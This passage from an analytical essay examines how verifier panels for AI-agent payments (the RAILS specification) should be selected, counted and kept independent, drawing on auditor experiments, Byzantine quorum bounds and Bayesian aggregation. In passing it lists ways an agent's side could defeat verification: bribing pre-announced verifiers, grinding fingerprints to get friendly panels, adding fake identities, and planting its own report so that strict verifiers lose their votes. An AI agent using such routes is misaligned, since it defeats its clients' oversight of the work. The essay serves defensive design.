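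Some evidence supports the general pattern. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Supporters of licensing include Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who published a similar idea in 2023. As Scholl presents their case, the safeguard is that the government can withdraw an auditor's licence if the auditor fails to secure the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark would also let auditors penalise a developer without dropping it as a customer. Supporters also expect competition to push auditors to develop better safety tests. Scholl answers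 that assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around for auditors but would also remove this competition.

The threat of losing a licence deters lax auditors only if somebody discovers the lax work in time, which did not happen with the rating agencies. Scholl's choice between randomness and competition seems less stark for a verifier registry, because an operator could assign verifiers at random and still pay accurate ones more, or draw them more often. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing the party that hired them, although this would not reward anyone for inventing a new kind of check.

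### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy of this sort on human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must file a yearly environmental audit, and they had always hired and paid the auditors themselves. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Despite these strict formal rules, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly 200 to 300 dollars. This was often less than the measurements alone would cost, which suggests that auditors did not take all of them.

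The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed with the old system. The other half, 233 plants according to 3ie, which helped fund the study, received a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
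- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the start of the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those of the agency.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. In the reformed group, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80%. Plants in that group also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread between readings), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

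Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so having better auditors cannot explain the result. Vetting verifiers when they join a registry may therefore not be enough, because the same qualified auditor behaved differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them.

The experiment cannot show what random assignment would have done alone, because every reformed plant received the whole package. An operator who copies only random assignment therefore has no evidence from Gujarat that it will work. Random assignment stopped plants from dismissing a strict auditor, but the repeat readings may have made auditors fear exposure, and the higher fee may have given them more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have separate, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. To isolate the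 effect of random assignment, they would have needed another group of plants that received randomly assigned auditors and no other reform.

The Gujarat model would also be harder to copy for some kinds of verifier. A second agency can measure the same chimney, and an operator can similarly rerun a package check, but there may be no equally firm answer to whether an essay or a design did what the customer wanted. RAILS does not specify who pays its verifiers, so a policy that follows the Gujarat model would also have to create the common pool.

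Registries of organisations face the same questions about money and independence. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. Such a register identifies auditors, but who pays them was still in dispute in 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded outside evaluation, although Accenture already did business with another part of Anthropic. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, got four working days with an OpenAI model, while a voluntary industry standard says that an independent evaluation often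 needs at least twenty. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and many experts have worked with the people they assess, so even a random draw would often pick an evaluator with ties to the company.

### The odds of drawing a corrupt panel

Random selection limits the power of corrupt verifiers but does not remove it. Suppose a registry contains 100 verifiers, 20 of them corrupt, and the policy draws five at random. All votes have equal weight, a simple majority decides, and the corrupt verifiers vote together. They control the panel if they hold at least three of the five seats:

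$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{5-k}}{\binom{100}{5}} = \frac{4{,}005{,}504}{75{,}287{,}520} \approx 5.3\%$$

The denominator is the number of possible panels of five. For each $k$, the numerator is the number of panels with $k$ corrupt members and $5-k$ honest ones.

The effect of a larger panel depends on how many entries in the registry are corrupt:

| Panel size | 20 of 100 corrupt | 40 of 100 corrupt | 60 of 100 corrupt |
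|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 23.5% | 76.5% |

Expanding the panel from five seats to eleven cuts the risk of a corrupt majority by a factor of seven when 20 verifiers in the registry are corrupt, but by only a quarter when 40 are. If most of the registry is corrupt, a larger panel makes a corrupt majority more likely.

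Fake identities do damage by raising the corrupt share of the registry. If the owner of the 20 corrupt verifiers adds 60 more under new names, half of the registry's 160 entries are corrupt. The chance of a corrupt majority on a panel of five rises from 5.3% to 50%, and adding seats no longer lowers it. One bulk transaction on Ethereum registered three times that many agents.

The table assumes that several verifiers answer the same question. If the operator drew Acme's only package checker from the same registry, there would be a 20% chance that the checker was corrupt, no matter how many other verifiers checked other things.

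The risk of drawing a corrupt panel also grows with repeated draws. At 5.3% per job, a thousand jobs will produce about 53 panels with a corrupt majority. If the agent's side can cancel a contract and sign a new one whenever it dislikes the panel, it has a 42% chance of getting at least one such panel in ten draws. The policy should therefore allow only one draw per job and treat a re-signed contract for the same work as the same job.

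### Drawing before or after the work

Because RAILS selects the mesh before the agent starts, the agent's side may learn who will judge the work. At Acme, it knows all six names from the contract. It then has up to 24 hours, the job's time limit, to approach the verifiers or shape the work to their habits. Even a party that would never offer a bribe benefits from knowing which language model will judge the work.

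The operator could instead draw the verifiers' names after the agent's side has signed and submitted the evidence envelope. The contract would still fix the questions, the number of verifiers and the evidence required, and the system could still set the collateral before work began. The agent's side could no longer tailor its evidence to particular verifiers, and it would have much less time to bribe them.

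Drawing verifiers at the last minute has practical drawbacks. A verifier may be busy when drawn, which delays payment. Some checks can't wait for a late draw because they have to happen during the job, for instance when a hardened machine runs the tests and attests the log. Others must be done by a particular person, such as the Acme engineer whose approval the contract requires. A late draw also gives little protection if only three verifiers qualify for a role, because the agent's side can prepare for all three. On appeal, the parties may already know who judged the case, and an agent that can add new evidence could tailor it to those verifiers. Drawing new verifiers for the appeal would avoid this.

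Whoever carries out the draw could also cheat. One safeguard is to fix the list of eligible verifiers and the selection formula at signing, then feed the formula a random number that neither party controls. The fingerprint of the evidence envelope would be a bad choice, because the agent's side could keep changing a trivial detail, such as a timestamp, until the fingerprint produced a friendly panel. In the example with 20 corrupt verifiers, this would take about 19 attempts on average, which a computer can make almost instantly. A number that an independent public source releases after the envelope is sealed avoids this problem, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check the result.

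The blockchain Algorand selects committee members by cryptographic sortition, in which each participant finds out privately whether it has been selected. Each participant combines a secret key with a shared public number, using a verifiable random function. The function produces a value that nobody else can predict and a proof that the participant calculated it correctly. If the value falls in the winning range, the participant joins the committee and publishes the proof with its vote. An outsider cannot tell whom to bribe until the vote is public.

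This method would need changes to work for a small verifier panel. If each of 100 verifiers has a 5% chance of selection, the panel has five members on average, but about 12% of the time it has fewer than three. Such swings matter less in Algorand because its committees are far larger. A corrupt verifier can also privately show its proof of selection to the agent's side and offer to sell its vote. Algorand sets each participant's chances by how much of its currency they hold, so splitting one account into fifty brings no advantage. In a verifier registry that gives every name an equal chance, a participant could improve their odds by registering under many names.

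## How many verifiers must agree, and how are their votes counted?

Even a fairly drawn panel has to turn several verdicts into one decision. Suppose five verifiers all answer the same question about a job, for instance whether the agent added an unapproved package. Each verifier passes 20% of defective work and refuses 10% of good work, and their errors are independent. If the policy accepts the work after $k$ or more passes, the panel's error rates are

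$$P(\text{false clear}) = \sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j}(0.2)^j(0.8)^{5-j}$$

$$P(\text{false refusal}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{5}{j}(0.9)^j(0.1)^{5-j}$$

The upper sum covers cases where at least $k$ verifiers miss a defect, and the lower sum covers cases where fewer than $k$ verifiers pass good work.

| Passes required | False clears | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.05% |
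| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 41.0% |

A majority vote of five verifiers produces fewer false clears and fewer false refusals than a single verifier. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates false clears, but it also refuses about 40% of good work. That share rises with more verifiers, and would reach 65% with ten.

The best number of passes to require depends on how common defects are and how much each kind of error costs. If 50 jobs in every 1,000 are defective, requiring four passes instead of three prevents about 2.6 false clears and causes about 69 extra false refusals. The fourth pass is worth requiring only if a false clear costs more than 27 times as much as a false refusal, and a fifth only if it costs more than about 970 times as much. If each false refusal costs $50 in extra review, the break-even costs of a false clear are about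 $1,350 for the fourth pass and $49,000 for the fifth.

### How many dishonest verifiers can a panel withstand?

These error rates assume that every verifier is honest. In a separate theory, engineers who build fault-tolerant computers call a component's fault "Byzantine" if the component can behave in any way at all, including sending deliberately false answers. In the milder "fail-stop" model, a broken component halts. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* describes protocols for both.

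Let $f$ be the largest number of bad verifiers that a panel of $n$ must withstand, and assume for now that all honest verifiers give the same correct answer. If bad verifiers fail only by ceasing to respond, $f+1$ verifiers are enough, because at least one verifier will answer, and any answer given is correct.

If bad verifiers can lie and the aggregator hears from everyone, the honest verifiers have to outnumber the liars:

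$$n - f > f \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 2f+1$$

A dishonest verifier can also stay silent, and the aggregator cannot tell it apart from an honest verifier that is slow. To be sure of ever reaching a decision, the aggregator has to act once $n-f$ answers have arrived. In the worst case, the $f$ missing verifiers are all honest and the $f$ liars have all answered. The honest answers that remain still have to outnumber the false ones:

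$$(n - f) - f > f \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 3f+1$$

A panel needs three members to withstand one dishonest verifier if the aggregator can wait for every member to answer, and four if it cannot. With four members, the aggregator acts once it has three answers and accepts the one that at least two of them share.

A deadline would let the operator return to $2f+1$ only if every honest verifier always meets it. That may be realistic for a script on a reliable server, but less so for an engineer who is asleep or a server that an attacker has flooded with requests.

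### When verifiers depend on shared records

A mesh also relies on records that change, such as the list of cancelled keys and the verifiers' reliability priors. An operator may keep copies on several servers so that no single server controls them. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) analyses this setting. A client that updates a record contacts one group of servers, called a quorum, and a client that reads it later may contact a different quorum. Any two quorums must overlap enough for the reader to find the latest version.

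The person updating the record and the person reading it may each have to proceed without $f$ servers, so only $n-2f$ servers are certain to have both received the update and answered the reader. Up to $f$ of those may give false answers, which leaves at least $n-3f$ that return the latest version. These must outnumber the $f$ servers that may give false answers, so $n-3f>f$, which means $n>4f$.

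Signed records need fewer servers, because a server cannot change one without the reader noticing. The overlap then needs only one honest server, which requires $n-2f>f$, or $n>3f$. The signature must also cover a timestamp, or a dishonest server could pass off an old record as the latest.

| Situation | Minimum | $f=1$ | $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, and the aggregator hears everyone | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
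| One vote, and the aggregator cannot wait for $f$ silent verifiers | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |
| Signed records on several servers | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |
| Unsigned records on several servers | $4f+1$ | 5 | 9 |

A verdict on a sealed evidence envelope falls under the first two rows, because the envelope does not change while verifiers examine it. A list of cancelled keys falls under the third row if its publisher signs it. In a similar example from Malkhi and Reiter, a faulty server cannot alter a signed certificate undetected, but it can ignore an update, which could hide the cancellation of a stolen key.

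Signatures do not reduce the number of verifiers needed for a vote, because a dishonest verifier can validly sign its own false verdict.

The bounds can also apply to groups instead of individual servers. Servers with the same administrator or software may fail together, and Malkhi and Reiter let the designer specify which groups might do so. If at most one group is faulty at a time, unsigned records need more than four groups and signed records need more than three, however many servers each group contains. Likewise, a panel of ten verifiers with only three owners is not guaranteed to withstand one corrupt owner if the aggregator may have to act before all three owners' verifiers have answered.

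Publishing the quorum also weakens security. In the basic design, readers know which combinations of failures the system can withstand, and an attacker who learns this knows which combinations would defeat it. Malkhi and Reiter also describe a version that hides this information from readers, who take the most common answer, but it needs at least $5f$ servers. A verifier policy that both parties sign lacks this protection, because the agent's side can see how many votes it would have to buy.

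### Why the bounds do not cover honest mistakes

These bounds assume that honest participants agree, which is reasonable for copies of a database. Babay's (2020) lecture slides, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe servers that start in the same state and apply the same deterministic updates in the same order, so they pass through the same sequence of states. A copy that differs from the rest is therefore faulty. Constraint verifiers running the same script behave like this, but language models and engineers do not. Two honest engineers may disagree about whether a repair is adequate.

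One response is to treat an honest mistake as another kind of fault. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* lists software bugs and operator mistakes alongside malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults. However, the number of mistaken verifiers changes from job to job, and nothing keeps it at or below $f$. A 2020 blog post on Castro and Liskov's earlier paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, discusses writing each copy of a program separately so that one bug does not affect more than a third of the copies. According to the post, this is difficult and does not always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

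The five verifiers from the start of this section show how much honest error matters. Five is $2f+1$ for $f=2$, so the panel should withstand two liars. If all five are honest, a majority rule accepts 5.8% of defective work. If one has taken a bribe to pass everything, only two of the other four need to miss the defect, and the rate rises to 18%. With two bribed, a single honest mistake among the other three is enough:

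$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

The number of liars never exceeds the limit, yet the panel accepts almost half of all defective work.

Requiring unanimity protects much better against bribed passes. With two of the five verifiers bribed, defective work gets through only if all three honest verifiers miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. But a single hostile verifier can block every payment, which might suit a client that wants to keep both the work and the fee.

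A larger panel with a threshold between the two extremes offers some protection against both false clears and false refusals. Suppose seven verifiers have the same error rates and five must pass the work. If all are honest, the panel accepts 0.5% of defective jobs and refuses 2.6% of good ones. One verifier bribed to pass everything raises false clears to 1.7%, and one that refuses everything raises false refusals to 11%. An operator should therefore calculate the error rates with $f$ dishonest verifiers on the panel, rather than assume that $2f+1$ or $3f+1$ members are enough.

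### How RAILS weights the votes

The default aggregator in RAILS gives each verifier the weight

$$\text{weight}_i = W_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{cls}(B_i) \succeq \varphi_O\big]$$

$W_i$ is the verifier's reliability prior. The bracketed term equals 1 if everything in the verifier's evidence basis $B_i$ meets the admissibility floor $\varphi_O$, and 0 otherwise. The aggregator adds up the weights for each verdict and selects the verdict with the largest total.

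The aggregator also reports its confidence in the result. The main specification makes confidence depend on how much weight supports the winning verdict. The notes for programmers recommend a different default, the weighted average of the surviving verifiers' own confidence scores:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i W_i c_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

These formulas can give very different results. If five equally weighted verifiers split three to two and each is completely sure of its verdict, the winning side has 60% of the weight, but the average confidence is 100%. With the average, a confident dissent raises the confidence reported for the majority's verdict. A policy that sets a minimum confidence should specify the formula.

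Operators can use another aggregator if it has two properties. Under admissibility monotonicity, replacing an item of evidence with a stronger one must never reduce confidence in the same verdict. Without this rule, a party could gain by holding back its best evidence. Under floor enforcement, if the basis for a verdict is below the floor, the aggregator must mark the result as disputed or unverifiable rather than return a confident verdict.

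### One surviving vote is enough for soundness

The guarantee that no payment instruction goes out on evidence below the floor, which RAILS calls soundness, follows from floor enforcement:

$$\text{Emit}(S) \Rightarrow \text{cls}(B) \succeq \varphi_O$$

Here $S$ is a settlement instruction and $B$ is the combined evidence basis of the surviving verifiers. The proof has three steps:

1. The system issues settlement instructions only for decisions that are not disputed.
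2. By floor enforcement, a decision can escape disputed status only if its basis meets the floor.
3. Verifiers declare their evidence honestly, by assumption, so the declared basis is the real one.

The proof does not depend on the number of verifiers. Suppose a policy selects five, and four lose their votes because they read the agent's own report. The fifth relied on an attested log and passes the work. Its evidence is now the whole basis and meets the floor, so the payment instruction is sound.

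Losing verifiers still makes a wrong decision more likely. With the earlier error rates, a majority of five accepts 5.8% of defective work, a majority of three accepts 10.4%, and one verifier accepts 20%. An operator who pays for five verifiers can end up with the protection of one, even though the formal guarantee still holds. A unanimity rule prevents this only if it also sets a minimum number of votes, because a single vote is always unanimous.

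If no verifiers remain, the recommended confidence formula divides zero by zero. The software needs an explicit rule for that case, and the safe choice is to treat the result as disputed.

### Recounting the Acme votes

The repair job at Acme shows how much the result depends on counting rules that the policy leaves out. The agent found that the payments service did not recognise repeated deliveries of the same notification. It added a check based on each delivery's identifier and wrote a test that sends a duplicate within the five-second window. It also installed `lodash.clonedeep`, the package nobody had approved, to copy the notification's data before changing it. The floor for releasing the fee was ATT.

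| Verifier | Verdict | Confidence | Weakest evidence used | Vote counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `v_scope` | Pass | 1.00 | ATT | Yes |
| `v_dependency` | Fail | 1.00 | ATT | Yes |
| `v_ci_receipt` | Pass | 0.95 | ATT | Yes |
| `v_semantic_llm` | Pass | 0.78 | SELF | No |
| `v_policy_authority` | Pass | 1.00 | ATT | Yes |
| `v_human_reviewer` | Pass | 0.85 | ATT | Yes |

With equal priors, 80% of the surviving weight is for a pass, so a single majority vote would release the full fee. For `v_dependency` to prevail by weight alone, its prior would have to exceed the other four priors combined. The designers still find a rule violation, explaining that the package check failed "unambiguously".

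Separate votes on performance and policy would not be enough to produce that result, because the natural policy panel (the scope, package and authority checkers) would clear the agent by two votes to one. To reach the reported decision, the aggregator must either count the votes on each rule separately and find a violation if any rule fails, or give the package checker a veto.

The engineer needs a veto too, because the contract requires the engineer's approval. If the engineer had refused, the counted votes would have been three passes and two fails, and the work would still have been accepted by majority.

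The charger purchase has the same gap, even though the designers say the aggregator handles each question separately there. Two surviving verifiers examined whether the agent had bought the right thing. One passed the purchase because the merchant had charged the card and shipped the unit, and the other failed it because the wattage was wrong. With equal priors the votes are tied, yet the decision is a fail. That result makes sense if a purchase must meet every acceptance criterion, and a policy could state that rule.

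The Acme decision also reports a confidence of 0.92. With equal weights, the recommended average comes to

$$\frac{1.00 + 1.00 + 0.95 + 1.00 + 0.85}{5} = 0.96$$

Including the AI judge would give 0.93. Unequal priors could produce 0.92, but if the other four had equal weights, the engineer would need almost four times the weight of each. The example lists no priors, so a reader cannot reproduce the figure.

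The same numbers show that the recommended average can violate the designers' own monotonicity rule. If the agent's report had been class ATT instead of SELF and nothing else had changed, the judge's vote would have counted, and its lower confidence would have reduced the average from 0.96 to 0.93. Stronger evidence would therefore have reduced confidence in the same verdict. The average does satisfy a narrower version of the rule, which is that stronger evidence never reduces the weight of the verifier that relied on it.

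### Combining votes by how informative they are

A Bayesian aggregator, which the designers mention as an alternative, avoids some of these problems by asking how much each verdict should change the odds that the work is good:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{good})}{P(s_i \mid \text{bad})}$$

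The product runs over the verifiers' verdicts $s_i$ and assumes their errors are independent. In the five-verifier example, a pass multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ and a fail divides them by $0.8/0.1 = 8$. A fail therefore shifts the odds more than a pass, although RAILS gives both the same weight.

If 5% of jobs are defective, the odds that the work is good start at 19 to 1. After three passes and two fails, they are about 27 to 1. The buyer should accept the work only when these odds exceed the cost of a false clear divided by the cost of a false refusal, which is why the earlier cost comparison also gave 27.

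The method also shows when a veto makes sense. A file-location checker is just as likely to pass a job with an unapproved package as one without, so its pass leaves the odds on the package question unchanged. Suppose the package checker catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails one clean job in a thousand. Its fail then divides the odds that the job is clean by 900, taking them from 19 to 1 in favour to about 47 to 1 against. Passes from verifiers that don't check packages should not reverse that, however many there are. If the package checker instead wrongly failed one clean job in five, the odds after a fail would still be about 4 to 1 in favour of a clean job, and most of the jobs it vetoed would be clean.

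RAILS's single reliability prior is harder to interpret. If it is a verifier's probability of being right on a pass-or-fail question, a prior of 0.5 describes a coin toss, and a coin toss should have no influence. RAILS gives it half a vote. Simply adding the priors can also let weak verifiers defeat a strong one. Suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time on both good and bad work, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the strong verifier passes a job and the other two fail it, the added weights are 0.9 against 1.2, so the fail wins. But the evidence favours a pass by four to one:

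$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

Weighting votes by overall accuracy can also favour careless verifiers. If 5% of jobs are defective, a verifier that passes everything is right 95% of the time. One that catches 80% of defects and refuses 10% of good work is right only 89.5% of the time, so it would receive a lower weight despite being far more useful. A policy should separately record how often each verifier passes defective work and how often it refuses good work.

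### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A Bayesian aggregator needs each verifier's error rate, which is hard to estimate because usually nobody knows for certain which past jobs were defective. Treating the panel's final decision as the truth would reduce the weight of verifiers that were right when the majority was wrong. If Acme had used a simple majority, its package checker would have lost weight for being the only one to report the violation.

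Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar problem with patient records. Different observers can record different answers about the same patient, and the correct one may never be available. Their method estimates each observer's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out the two steps that the method repeats:

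1. Use the current estimates of the error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is for each task.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each worker's error rates again.

The method estimates each type of error separately, so an operator can distinguish a verifier that misses defects from one that rejects good work. It also allows more than two answers, so an operator could include abstention as one of them.

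A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose verifiers 1, 2 and 3 make independent errors and are right with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, whether the work is good or bad. Two verifiers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of jobs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

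$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(0.48)(0.32)}{0.24} = 0.64$$

If verifier 1 is better than chance, it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 70% for verifier 3. No one needs to know which jobs were defective to calculate these figures.

The calculation fails if verifiers share errors, because verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often and so look accurate. It also requires several verifiers to answer the same question on many jobs. Acme's panel would provide almost no usable data, since each of its specialists answers a different question. An operator could collect the data by having several verifiers answer the same question on a sample of jobs, and could check the estimates with test jobs whose defects it knows.

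### What a quorum rule has to state

The word "quorum" can refer to two numbers, and a policy needs both. One is the minimum number of valid verdicts the aggregator must receive before it may decide. The other is the share of those verdicts that must agree. If the six in Acme's policy is the minimum number of valid verdicts, its panel never had a quorum, because only five valid verdicts remained.

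The share depends on who is in the denominator. Suppose nine verifiers receive a job. Four pass it, two fail it, one abstains, one never answers and one loses its vote for relying on weak evidence. A rule that requires "more than half" can then give three different results:

| Verifiers in the denominator | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that voted pass or fail | 4 of 6 | Accept |
| Those and the abstainer | 4 of 7 | Accept |
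| Everyone except the disqualified verifier | 4 of 8 | Tie |
| All nine | 4 of 9 | Refuse |

Approvals can be counted as a share of the valid votes or of all assigned verifiers. Using only valid votes makes it easier to reach a decision, but gives the agent's side a reason to get strict verifiers' votes excluded, which it could do by slipping its own report into material they are likely to read. Using all assigned verifiers removes that benefit, since every lost vote makes acceptance harder, but good work can then be blocked because verifiers are absent.

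The denominator can differ between actions on the same job. Acme's floor is ATT for releasing the fee but only WIT for holding the collateral, so a verifier that relied on the engineer's signed comment would count towards the hold but not the release.

Abstentions need their own rule because RAILS lets a verifier abstain but still counts its weight in the default vote. If verifiers holding most of the weight abstain, the panel's verdict can be "abstain". The specification blocks settlement only when a verdict is "disputed", so an "abstain" verdict would pass to the settlement stage, and the settlement policy would have to cover what happens to the money. It would be safer to treat an abstaining panel as one that has failed to reach a quorum.

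The policy should set a deadline for verdicts and specify what happens when a verifier misses it. Counting a missed deadline as a fail lets any verifier block payment by doing nothing, and counting it as a pass would be worse. The operator can instead draw a replacement verifier, as long as the policy limits the number of draws.

Ties can occur on any panel with an even number of votes, including an odd-numbered panel that has lost a member. With unequal priors, exact ties are rare, but one side may win by a trivial margin, so a minimum margin is more useful than a rule for ties alone. The policy also has to name each verifier that holds a veto and the question that veto covers. For example, the package checker's veto should not let it reject the work over objections to the agent's tests.

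For Acme's package question, the operator could draw three package checkers with different owners and require at least two valid verdicts within an hour. If all the valid verdicts are passes, the question is cleared. Any fail holds the payment while an engineer inspects the package list, and the engineer's finding settles only this question. If fewer than two valid verdicts arrive, the operator draws replacements once and, if there are still too few, sends the case to arbitration.

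### When the panel cannot decide

A human arbiter's single vote may not be enough to settle a case. Suppose six equally weighted verifiers split three to three. The arbiter's vote makes it four to three, so the majority has 57% of the weight. If the policy requires 80%, the case is still unresolved.

The averaging formula has the same weakness. If the six verifiers' confidence averages 0.6, adding an arbiter with a confidence of 0.95 raises the average to only 0.65. A newly registered arbiter also starts with a reliability prior of 0.5, so it could count for less than an established script.

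A policy could instead let the arbiter decide the disputed question outright. This would resolve more cases, but the decision would again depend on one person, who might make a mistake or take a bribe. An intermediate option is to let one arbiter decide disputes below a certain contract value and require two or three arbiters above it.

The evidence floor applies to arbiters too, so an arbiter who relies on a summary that includes the agent's unverified account forfeits their vote. The arbiter's file should therefore separate admissible evidence from background material. An unsigned note may clearly reveal a defect and still be inadmissible. The arbiter can look for stronger evidence of the same defect, but if there is none, the proper result may be "unverifiable" even though everyone involved knows what went wrong.

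The specification sets no limit on the number of appeals, so a party that gains from delay could keep appealing. Each appeal requires a new decision before the payment can become final, and each new decision appears to restart the waiting period, which runs from the time of the decision. The policy should cap the number of appeals or charge for unsuccessful ones.

Repeated appeals also give defective work more chances to pass. If the agent's side can put the same defective job before three fresh panels of five, each deciding by majority, the chance that at least one accepts it is

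$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^3 \approx 16\%$$

The appeal panel should therefore be larger than the original panel or need more votes to overturn the original decision. It should also see the evidence behind the original verdicts, so that the agent's side cannot win by leaving out an inconvenient item the second time.

A decision can become final only if no serious conflict among the verifiers remains open, but the specification does not define a serious conflict. At Acme, this condition is treated as met although the remaining verifiers split four to one. Either a single dissent does not count as a serious conflict, or an unstated rule resolved it. An operator who wants every dissent on a safety question to delay payment would have to write that into the policy.

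If neither an arbiter nor an appeal resolves a disputed case, it closes as "unverifiable" and the system issues no settlement instruction. The specification releases collateral when the parties cancel a job, but it has no rule for the fee or collateral in an unverifiable case. If the money goes back to the client by default, the client gains from deadlock and may prefer verifiers that abstain. An agent with weak work gains by submitting evidence that nobody can assess if the default favors the agent's side. The parties could split the fee, or hold it until someone produces better evidence or a fixed date passes, but they need to agree on this before they sign.

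## How independent are the verifiers?

Most of the error rates calculated so far assume that verifiers make their mistakes independently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the same assumption in 1785 in what is now called his jury theorem. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

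$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This probability rises towards one with every pair of voters added if $p$ is above one half, and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half. If each verifier catches 80% of defects, the formula gives 94.2% for a panel of five and 98.0% for a panel of nine.

Two verifiers are independent here if, among defective jobs, knowing that one missed the defect doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. Verifiers with different owners and no contact can still fail this condition, because some defects are hard for all of them to detect.

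### Five verifiers with shared blind spots

Take the same five verifiers as before, each of which passes 20% of defective work. To model shared blind spots, give every defective job its own miss probability $q$, close to 0 for an obvious defect and close to 1 for a well-hidden one. If $q$ follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, its average is still 0.2, and the correlation between any two verifiers' misses is

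$$r = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8 + 1} = 0.5$$

The number of verifiers that miss a defect, $K$, then follows a beta-binomial distribution, where $B$ is the beta function:

$$P(K=k) = \binom{5}{k} \frac{B(k+0.2,\; 5-k+0.8)}{B(0.2,\; 0.8)}$$

A majority accepts the job if three, four or five verifiers miss the defect, which happens with probability $0.0634 + 0.0563 + 0.0591 = 17.9\%$. The same method, with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, applies to good work, which each verifier refuses 10% of the time.

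| Passes required | False clears, independent | False clears, $r = 0.5$ | False refusals, independent | False refusals, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 11.5% | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 5.9% | 41.0% | 21.0% |

The majority is now barely better than a single verifier, which would accept 20% of defective work. Even with an unlimited number of verifiers of the same kind, the majority would still accept about 17%, because $q$ is above one half for that share of defective jobs, so most verifiers miss the defect.

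When verifiers share errors, unanimity loses most of its protection too, but it also refuses less good work. False alarms tend to fall on the same jobs, so requiring five passes refuses about half as much good work as it would if errors were independent. If 5% of jobs are defective, the fifth pass is worth requiring once a false clear does about 27 times as much harm as a false refusal, compared with 970 times with independent errors. An operator that finds its verifiers share errors may therefore do better to require more passes than to hire more verifiers.

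### The effective number of verifiers

A standard formula expresses this loss as a smaller panel. If every pair of $n$ verifiers has correlation $r$, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for a fully independent panel of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With five verifiers and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives $5/3$, or about 1.7 effective verifiers. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$, so no panel with this correlation can have more than two effective verifiers. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers.

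The effective number of verifiers is a useful warning, but it can't be converted directly into an error rate. It describes the spread of an average, whereas the rate of false clears, when every verifier must agree to clear, depends on how often they all fail at once. It also uses the average correlation, which can hide two verifiers that are near-copies of each other.

### Programs written by separate teams

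Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone used language models as judges. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

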